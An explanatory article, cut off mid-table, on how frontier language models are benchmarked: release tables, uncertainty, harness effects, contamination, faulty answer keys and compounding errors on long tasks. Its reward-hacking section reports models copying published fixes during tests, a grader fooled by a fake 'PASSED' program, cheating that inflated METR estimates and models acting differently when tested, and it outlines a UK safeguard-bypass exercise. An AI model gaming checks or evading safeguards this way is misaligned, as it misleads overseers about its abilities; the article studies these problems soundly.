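# Independent testing of frontier language models: multi-step reasoning, error correction and edge cases

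## What a capability profile is and how it differs from a release announcement

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, take in text, and often images, and write text or code. Vendors, the companies that make or sell these models, publish test scores with almost every release to win customers. A capability profile is a set of measurements showing what a model does well, badly and inconsistently, instead of one overall score. Much of the data for a profile comes from independent testers, who measure models they did not make, although a vendor may still fund them or control their access to its models.

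### A release table, row by row

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. The table on the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, compares it with older and cheaper Claude models and with one model each from OpenAI and Google. Each row is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A selection:

| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Anthropic's notes |
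|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% | Fable at Xhigh effort, Carbon at Medium |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% | |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% | 64.8% | 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 |
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3% | 67.6% | 61% | – | Mythos 5.2 in place of Fable, GPT-6 Cyber in place of Astra, Opus without safeguards; tasks differ by lab |
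| AA-Briefcase (office work), rubric | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% | 61.8% | |
| AA-Briefcase, Elo | 1785 | 1800 | 1569 | 1611 | |
| RoboDojo Sim (robotics) | 64.9% | 39.4% | 29.8% | – | Run internally |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 74.2% | 67.7% | 57.2% | – | With tools |

Anthropic says Fable averaged 49.1% on FrontierCode, where a model has to write changes good enough to merge into real open-source projects. That score comes from the set-up Anthropic used and doesn't mean Fable will finish half of anyone's programming jobs. Fable's eight-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon isn't a comparison of the models alone, because Fable ran at a higher effort setting. Anthropic generally used the highest effort available for the table, but it ran Fable at Xhigh rather than Max, the top setting. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the likely reason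 from the system card, the long technical document that accompanies a release: Fable cost more and scored lower at Max.

The 76.3% and 61% in the cybersecurity row can't be used to rank the models, because each lab used its own tasks. The 76.3% is also the score for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic reserves for vetted users. It is the same underlying model as Fable, with looser safeguards. Most customers get Fable, and Anthropic routes many of their cybersecurity and biology queries to weaker models. This routing can also disrupt outside tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the earlier Fable 5 refused some testers' prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

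AA-Briefcase appears twice because it is scored in two ways. Fable meets more of the written requirements (the rubric), while Opus 5.5 does slightly better in head-to-head comparisons, which produce an Elo rating. On the usual Elo scale, a 15-point lead means winning about 52 of every 100 comparisons, so the two models are nearly level on that measure. Readers can't infer anything about Carbon from the dashes in its column. The table doesn't give a margin of error or the number of attempts behind any score.

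Anthropic also chose the rows. By Franzen's count, one of the two new Claude models leads on 13 of the 15 score lines. In the system card for the previous version, Anthropic said it ran most evaluations in-house and generally took rivals' figures from their own published results or public leaderboards. A single row can therefore mix several companies' testing methods.

Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a different selection of results. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company promised "better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens" (tokens are the word fragments by which vendors measure and bill text). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists the supporting figures, including a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2, at 5% of the cost, on Agents' Last Exam. This test of multistep professional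 work does not appear in Anthropic's table. OpenAI disclosed that Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over.

Outside testing of the same model gave more mixed results. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Fable 5.2. Astra scored higher on Terminal-Bench-Science, building interactive 3D scenes and robotics (79 against 75), but lower on factual knowledge and a set of physics problems. These separate results begin to form a capability profile, and they are more useful than the overall rank to someone choosing a model to plan a robot's movements.

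### The vocabulary, with one example

Suppose a tester writes fifty questions, each with one correct arrival time, to find out how well a model reads bus timetables. The questions and the marking rule together make up the benchmark. One attempt at one question is called a run, or in some papers a rollout. While working out its answer, the model may write "23:40 plus fifty minutes is 24:30, so half past midnight", and this written reasoning is called the trace.

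The harness is the software around the model. It passes on the question, gives the model a search tool for the timetable, stores its notes, allows a second try if the reply comes back empty, and cuts the model off after ten minutes. Changing any of these may change the score even when the model stays the same. R&D World (2026) collected examples from vendors' documents. Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.5% with them. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, it scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents.

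Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Claude Fable 5 had five levels, from low to max, according to *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article. At a higher level, a model may get a few more bus times right, but it usually costs more. For Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode, Franzen gives an average cost of $6.72 per task at High and $44.70 at Max.

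Suppose the model answers "half past midnight" and the answer key has "00:30". A program that compares the two character by character marks the answer wrong, so testers often give both to an LLM judge, a language model used to grade another model's answers. FrontierCode relies partly on an LLM judge to decide whether code is fit to merge, which is much harder than deciding whether two times agree.

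If the model gets 40 of the 50 questions right, its score is 80%. Those 50 questions are only a sample of the timetable questions the tester could have written, and the model might have scored higher or lower on another 50. A confidence interval is the range of values compatible with the measurement, given the number of questions or runs. For 40 out of 50, the usual 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so 42 correct answers from a rival model would not show that it reads timetables better.

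Real benchmarks are often about this small. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of how it compiles its index, lists 70 tasks for Terminal-Bench-Science and 66 for Terminal-Bench 4.0, with three runs of each. The repeat runs measure how consistent a model is on those tasks but do not add new ones. Vellum, a company that sells tools for building with AI, gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model's Terminal-Bench-Science score in the previous Claude release. Doubling that gives a rough 95% interval of seven to nine points either way. If the newer scores are about as uncertain, Fable 5.2's lead of 6.5 points over GPT-6 Astra could be mostly luck, though a task-by-task comparison might give a clearer answer than two separate intervals.

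Some intervals are much wider. In March 2026, the research group METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to estimate the length of tasks it could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The estimate was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

### Can it, does it usually, does it always

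A score of 80% doesn't show whether a model can ever do a task, usually does it, or always does it. Suppose two models are tested on the same 50 bus questions. Model A gets the same 40 right and the same 10 wrong on every run. Model B has an 80% chance of getting each question right on each run. Both average 80% over many runs.

If each model attempts every question five times, Model A still solves the same 40 questions every time and never solves the other ten. Model B will almost certainly solve all 50 at least once, but it will get only about a third of them right all five times. Model B is clearly the better choice if someone can easily check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Model A is safer if the answers are published without being checked, for example on a bus-stop sign, provided that somebody has found out which ten questions it fails.

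Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all k runs are correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, the chance that a single run is correct. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises. A vendor who reports the best of many runs beside a rival's single run is comparing different quantities.

Release announcements tend to show what a model can do at least once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two solved problems in the physics of black holes, three working electronic devices designed from scratch, and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours. These are large achievements, and in mathematics one success may be enough, because a proof remains valid once it is found. But a list of successes doesn't show how many attempts fail for each one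 that works, which a company needs to know before it lets an agent work unsupervised on its customer records.

Most of the evaluations in Artificial Analysis' index test whether a model usually succeeds, with one to five runs per task and pass@1 as a common measure. METR's task-length estimate uses a lower threshold, which a model can meet even if it fails half its attempts.

### Three abilities that can come apart

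Multi-step reasoning is the ability to work through a problem with many interdependent steps, such as planning a journey with six changes of bus where every connection depends on the last arrival. Error correction is the ability to notice and fix mistakes. For example, a model might plan the journey from the weekday timetable, find that a connection doesn't exist, realise that the day is a Sunday and start again. Edge-case handling is the ability to deal with valid but unusual input, such as a bus that leaves just before the clocks go back or a question about a stop that was never on the route.

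A model could score well on long journeys because it rarely makes mistakes, in which case it may never have had to correct one. Another model could reach the same score by making many mistakes and catching most of them. The final answers do not distinguish the two models, though the models would behave very differently if the timetable contained a misprint. An average also hides failures on edge cases, because few questions test them. If two of the fifty questions involve a change of clocks and the model fails both, it can still score 96%.

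*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares published results for 34 models from 10 labs on two tests: SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix faults in real software, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.72 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one), and this is the best argument for having an overall index. But a particular model's coding score is only a loose guide to its science score. Amin's formula predicts the science score to within about 16 points either way, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13 points below its prediction. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on coding but spread over 9.1 points on science.

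Amin ran no tests and relied mostly on vendor-reported scores. The models date from June 2024 to March 2026, so part of the correlation may reflect newer models being better at everything. The study covered coding and science, which are subject areas, and did not measure error correction or edge cases. Still, it weakens any assumption that a high score on one benchmark guarantees a high score on another.

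Even within a single subject, a model can get better in one way and worse in another. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones. An announcement could truthfully report only the gain in correct answers. Artificial Analysis scores accuracy and the avoidance of false answers separately in its test of factual knowledge.

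An earlier OpenAI model shows how widely one model's scores can vary between tasks. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and cited 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like interactive tasks. The same page reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer. Anthropic's table lists a score of 29.8% on simulated robotics, from a test that Anthropic ran. These scores don't contradict each other, because mathematics and robot control are different work.

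### Who does the testing

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could become dangerous by acting or doing research on their own. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) combined Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks with a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and a small number of its own tests over ten business days. METR focuses on risk, so it examines AI research skills most closely, and its findings are less useful to someone buying office software. It also words its findings narrowly. In its summary on Mythos 5.2, the successor model, METR (2026) called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", based mainly on one task and information from Anthropic.

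Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, runs benchmarks on new models and builds its own, including FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded. It is interested in tests that are hard enough to keep registering progress. Developers can also use such a tester's comments in their advertising. OpenAI quoted Epoch's Greg Burnham on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, in a remark about the end of one era and the beginning of another.

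Artificial Analysis runs nine evaluations under its own conditions, keeps five of them private, and averages the results into an index with fixed weights, a quarter each for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. It is a business and wants everyone to consult the index, which it describes as "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric". The weights are a judgement about what matters, and a reader with different needs could fairly choose others.

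Government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test models mainly for security threats, such as those in hacking or biology, rather than for everyday skills like working with spreadsheets. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) names both as collaborators. It also says that OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that no payment depends on the results.

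Academics tend to build a new test around one suspected weakness and publish the method in enough detail for others to repeat it. A striking failure makes a better paper than a dull success, so published results may overrepresent failures.

Vendors also report scores for competitors' models, which they either measure themselves or copy from published results. They have the money and engineers to test these models well, but they also have the most obvious interest in the result and little reason to work out which settings suit a competitor's model best.

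## How the test set-up and faulty tests change a score

### From prompt to grade

Suppose a test question is about a bus that leaves at 23:40 and arrives fifty minutes later, at 00:30. The tester makes several choices between writing the question and recording a mark. These choices can change the score, and testers have measured some of these effects on larger tasks.

The wording of a prompt can affect a model's score. Asking for the time in 24-hour format stops a simple marking program from rejecting a correct answer such as "half past midnight". Wording can also change how a model approaches a task. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain reported, without giving a figure, that models tried to look up known solutions more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

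The tester also has to decide how to give the model a document. GDP.pdf is a test with 100 tasks based on long professional documents. Artificial Analysis gives each model the extracted text, plus page images if the model can read them. Surge AI, which created the test, sends the original PDF to the model vendor's own document reader. The two companies also use different LLM judges, and Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, although the tasks are the same.

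Tools usually raise a model's score. Claude Mythos 5 scored 5.5 points higher with them on Humanity's Last Exam. On long tasks, a model also needs a way to keep track of what it has done. Some harnesses use compaction, which condenses the earlier work when the record gets too long. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated hacking exercises when the harness had this feature. Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench 4.0 without compaction, so its scores may be lower than those a customer would get from a vendor's own coding product.

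Testers need a rule for runs that fail for reasons other than a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index 方法论*, the Chinese version of the methodology for its coding index, says that if a vendor's safety filter blocks a run, the run is repeated up to ten times and scores zero if every attempt is blocked. If the model itself refuses, the run scores zero immediately. When filters and refusals block 2% of runs, the index score could be up to 2 points too low.

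Reasoning effort can have a larger effect. Jain reported scores for Claude Opus 4.8 at five effort settings on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real software bugs in several programming languages. Cursor ran the test in an ordinary set-up and in a sealed one, where the model couldn't search the web or the project's history for the original fix.

| Reasoning effort | Ordinary set-up | Sealed set-up |
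|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| Medium | 81.9% | 77.8% |
| High | 83.1% | 79.3% |
| Xhigh | 88.9% | 80.7% |
| Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |

Raising reasoning effort from low to max added almost 12 points in the ordinary set-up and fewer than 8 in the sealed one, so some of the apparent gain probably came from finding existing answers. In the sealed set-up, GPT-5.5 scored 74.2% at medium effort and 74.4% at xhigh, so subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct for effort. Effort may also change how consistently a model answers the same question.

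Limits on tokens or time can lower a model's score. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which models attack a simulated computer network. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. A score from that test therefore depends on the token limit, and a higher limit might improve it. In Artificial Analysis' coding index, a run that exceeds the time limit gets zero, however close the model was to finishing.

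A program has to find the answer in the model's reply. If the model writes "The journey takes 50 minutes, so the bus arrives at 00:30", a program that takes the first number will record 50 instead of 00:30. Errors can also occur in coding tests, where a program runs checks on the model's code and reads the results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found two faults in the grading program for one popular benchmark, neither related to the quality of the model's code. The program assigned results to the wrong file and dropped some failures on 47 tasks. Elsewhere it started up to 128 processes to run a few small tests, crashed, and reported that no tests had run.

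An LLM judge often marks longer answers, such as business reports, and may favour work from its own model family. To reduce this bias in AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis divides the marking among three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The same judge marks a given requirement for every model.

The harness doesn't always change the score much. Dan and colleagues found that changing the harness for open-weight models affected cost more than accuracy.

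### Matching the harness to the claim

Measuring the most a model can do requires a different harness from ranking two models. OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for outside testers separates three kinds of claim.

A tester may want to show that a model can do a certain kind of task under strong elicitation, meaning a serious attempt to draw out its best performance. For the bus questions, this might mean a good search tool, a calculator, the highest useful effort setting and enough time. OpenAI recommends the strongest credible set-up that a capable user would reasonably choose. If the tester leaves out an obvious tool and the model fails, the failure is weak evidence about what the model can do. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the tester should report it as a lower bound.

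A controlled comparison keeps the questions, scoring and budget fixed, and supports the claim that one model is better than another under the same conditions. The tester can use one harness for every model or a small set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. OpenAI gives the example of METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete. When METR added tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and tested models again. However, a shared harness may suit some models better than others.

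The remaining claim is that a model's safeguards will stop a particular kind of attacker. To test this, the tester has to use the strongest attack that such a person could credibly carry out on a stated budget. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a method that got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept reapplying the method over long exchanges. Testing only simple prompts would not have shown whether the safeguards could stop attackers who try anything more advanced.

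Release tables often don't distinguish clearly between the first two claims. Anthropic's FrontierCode row uses unequal effort settings, so by OpenAI's standard it compares differently configured systems and should be labelled as such. Differences in set-up also contributed to the dispute over the FrontierMath score of OpenAI's o3.

OpenAI sells models, so it has a stake in its advice on how to test them. It asks outside testers to run its models in Codex at least once, and it suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing companies' models. Competitors can inspect Codex because it is open source, but a harness built by one competitor is not obviously neutral. Strong elicitation also tends to raise scores, which helps to sell a model for office work or programming. But a high score on dangerous skills such as hacking is unwelcome and may lead to restrictions, so the advice on elicitation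 can also work against OpenAI's commercial interest.

### Questions the model has already seen

If the fifty bus questions and their answers were on a public website when a vendor collected its training data, a model may reproduce memorized answers without being able to read a timetable. This is called contamination. OpenAI also uses the term for cases where a model finds the answers online during the test.

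One way to check whether a model saw the test questions during training is to use questions written after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Dan and colleagues mention two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, that keep collecting new bug reports for this reason. A lower score on new questions suggests the model had seen the old ones, though the new questions may simply be harder. The questions have to be replaced regularly, because the next model will have a later cutoff.

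Another way is to change the details of a public question. If the bus leaves at 23:25 instead of 23:40, a model that works out the answer will get 00:15, but one that relies on memory may still give 00:30. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of long programming projects, changes the account balances and transaction limits in public tests for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, so a model that has memorised the published results will get the new ones wrong.

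Testers can also keep their questions secret in a private holdout. Artificial Analysis uses a private set of 657 business tasks for its version of AutomationBench. When it updated its test of factual knowledge, it removed the 600 questions it had already published. But outsiders can't check a private answer key for mistakes. To test a model that runs only on its vendor's servers, the tester also has to send the questions there and trust the vendor not to train on them.

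With a public test whose scores are already out, statistics may help. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for inflated scores on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition often used to test models. They compared each model's score with its score on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems, using this formula:

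logit(AIME 2025 score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × newer + error

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. "Newer" is 1 for models released after February 6, 2025, whose training data could have included the AIME questions, and 0 for earlier models. All the models came out after MATH-500, so leaked MATH-500 questions could have helped any of them. A positive γ means the newer models do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict.

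Zhang and colleagues had 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores. They found a positive shift (γ) with a p-value of 0.15, meaning that if there were no real shift, chance alone would produce one at least this large about 15% of the time. This isn't clear evidence of inflation, but they couldn't rule out a modest amount. The release date is also a rough guide to what was in the training data, because a model released in March 2025 may have finished most of its training before the competition. Even a clear positive result wouldn't have proved contamination, since newer models might really have become better at competition problems.

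The US government has started a blind testing programme that could reduce the need for such detective work. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) published the road map for its AI Technology Evaluation. Organisations provide unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Developers can't train on the questions, and all models are scored the same way.

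The programme began with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* list the subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and video events. All three involve image analysis, according to NIST's announcement, so they don't yet show how well a model follows a long argument. NIST plans to expand the programme to hundreds of tests and warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

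### Wrong answers in the key

Keeping questions secret doesn't help if the answer key is wrong. If the key for the bus question wrongly listed 00:20, a model that answered correctly would lose the mark, and a worse model that made the same mistake as the question-setter would gain it.

Wrong answer keys have been a serious problem for Humanity's Last Exam, which *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) presents as a test at the frontier of human knowledge. Experts from around the world wrote its 2,500 questions. The organisers tried each question on leading models and removed it if any of them answered correctly (Texas A&M University, 2026). This kept the exam hard but also made wrong keys more common.

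Suppose 5 out of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and the models can answer 80% of the other 95. A filter that removes the questions models answer correctly takes out 76 sound questions and leaves 19. If no model happens to give the wrong answer in the key, all five faulty questions stay, and the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that were wrong or misleading according to the published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully.

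In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 99 physics questions and found that 16 reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would have scored about 84%. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One on metal fatigue required a standard number of loading cycles, and the key assumed ten million, although one million is equally common. Yeadon and colleagues selected text-only problems with several steps and an exact answer, not a random sample, so the error rate for the whole exam could be higher or lower. They also found that LLM judges relied too heavily on the key, which makes errors in it more harmful.

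The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created Humanity's Last Exam, have released a refined version called HLE-Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis, they cleaned and revised the questions with help from research communities and kept 1,000, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond without tools, so its results can't be compared with the 74.2% in Anthropic's release table, which Fable 5.2 scored on the original exam with tools.

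### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Coding benchmarks use tests as their answer key. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model has to fix a real bug reported in one of twelve open-source Python projects. Hidden tests, mostly written by the programmers who fixed the original bug, check the model's fix. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Vendors reported scores on this subset in many releases, and Amin's comparison of coding and science used it for the coding scores.

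In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One hidden test required a function called get_annotation, but the bug report didn't mention that name, so a model could fix the bug and still fail the test by choosing another name.

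The 59.4% applies only to those 138 difficult tasks. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark, and OpenAI didn't audit the rest. If none of the 82 could be solved without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left about three points for real progress.

To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different vendors over as many as 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one bug from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's number, reproduced details of the task's description and fix. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this. The results show that all three models had seen some of the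 tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its public part has 731 tasks from eleven projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The fixes often involve several files, and each task includes a written list of requirements, which should have prevented the missing function name problem. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

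By July OpenAI had also withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 faulty tasks, and a separate team of engineers identified 249. In one task, the instructions called for a single space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. An outside audit described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

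Replacing one faulty test can change a ranking. In mid-June Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 running in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, at 73. GPT-5.5 hadn't changed, but its score of 31 on SWE-bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests, no longer counted. The current index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, uses neither SWE-bench Pro nor DeepSWE.

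In October, Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version. They changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). This is more than twice OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks, but it counts every task-specific repair, and for 223 tasks the only such repair was to the grading files. They removed 89 tasks. When they corrected a task's instructions after an audit, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original solution had to solve the task from the new text.

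On the remaining 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and the weakest of the eleven systems tested scored 87.2%. On a harder set of 51 tasks, the same systems scored from 52.9% to 98.0%. The repair method may have given some models a small advantage. One of the audits looked for unfair failures by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so a task that wrongly failed either of them was more likely to be repaired or removed than one that wrongly failed a Gemini model.

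### Passing the check without doing the task

Reward hacking means getting credit from the scoring system without doing the intended work. Dan and colleagues give an extreme example from the original version of SWE-bench Pro. A simple script could get full marks without fixing the bug by replacing the Python program on the test computer with one that printed "PASSED".

Jain documented a more ordinary case with Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. Cursor built an AI auditor to read the records of all 731 of the model's runs on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor wasn't told which runs had passed. In 57% of the runs, Opus had found the published fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the project's stored history, which included later changes. Opus had retrieved the answer in 63% of the successful runs.

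Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the test again. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Opus had retrieved about 400 of its successful fixes in the first run, but it solved only about 100 fewer tasks in the second, so it could probably have solved most of those bugs by itself. Some of the drop may also come from blocking legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

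Cursor sells its own model, Composer 2.5, which fell even further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The company had little to gain from publishing that result, though it also promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer led Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% in the ordinary set-up but trailed by 71.6% to 76.1% in the sealed one.

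Programmers save time at work by looking up known fixes, so a test of everyday usefulness could reasonably let a model do the same. But a score earned this way doesn't show how well the model would do on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

Datacurve's audit, reported in VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, also found Claude reading solutions in the stored history. The Center for AI Safety hides the history and blocks GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, but its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that the official copies of the benchmark may still lack these protections. Two testers can therefore both report a SWE-bench Pro score even though only one has blocked access to the answers.

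Reward hacking can also distort estimates of how long a task a model can handle. METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers found that the model had cheated on some tasks and METR stopped counting those as successes.

Better grading software can prevent some cheating. In *Multi-step SWE*, the grader rebuilds the program from the model's source code and runs it under a restricted account that can't read the expected answers or change the score. The designers also attacked their own grader during development, looking for ways to earn credit without doing the work. Even with a secure grader, models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

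## Long chains of steps

A model that plans a single bus connection correctly 99 times out of 100 will get a journey of 69 connections right only about half the time, if each connection depends on the last and the model never goes back to fix a mistake.

### How errors compound

The simplest model of a long task makes four assumptions. Every step has the same probability p of success, the result of one step doesn't affect the next, the model never repairs a mistake, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ. To find the length at which the model succeeds half the time, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

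n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps, and for p = 0.999 it is about 693. The other columns below replace 0.5 with other success rates.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

If a model's error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, it can finish tasks about ten times as long. On a benchmark of single steps, the same improvement raises the score from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than a point that a fifty-question test couldn't detect. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that progress can look slow on short questions while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly.

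### Testing execution alone

A long task can fail because the model chose a bad plan, lacked a fact, or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that leaves only the last cause, by supplying the knowledge in a dictionary and the plan as a series of words to look up. The dictionary paired 100 five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers, add them to a running total and report the result. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, the total after those two words is 57.

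They first tested seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on one word per turn and without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Within each family, the larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although most of the smaller ones were also nearly perfect at the start.

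The models made almost no errors when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. They made more errors when they had to look up numbers and keep a running total, and they got worse at this as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline isn't just one early mistake carried forward.

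The two likely explanations were that the conversation was getting longer and that it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length matters. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose. They call this effect, in which past errors in the context make new errors more likely, self-conditioning. They hypothesize that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to follow a record of bad sums with another bad sum.

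Models with more than 200 billion parameters had the same problem. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they got worse as the researchers added errors to it.

Thinking did remove the effect, at least on this task. Qwen3 models trained to write out reasoning before answering were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. The training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a plausible continuation, or they may have had less to imitate because the harness deleted their earlier reasoning. Telling the Gemma models to think step by step didn't remove the effect. Showing a non-thinking model only its most recent turns helped a lot, but that works here because the model needs only the latest total. It would work poorly on tasks where later turns depend on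 much earlier ones.

In another experiment the models received all the words at once. The researchers searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six words. DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model, managed more than 100, and four others went further:

| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Errors per step, if constant |
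|---|---|---|
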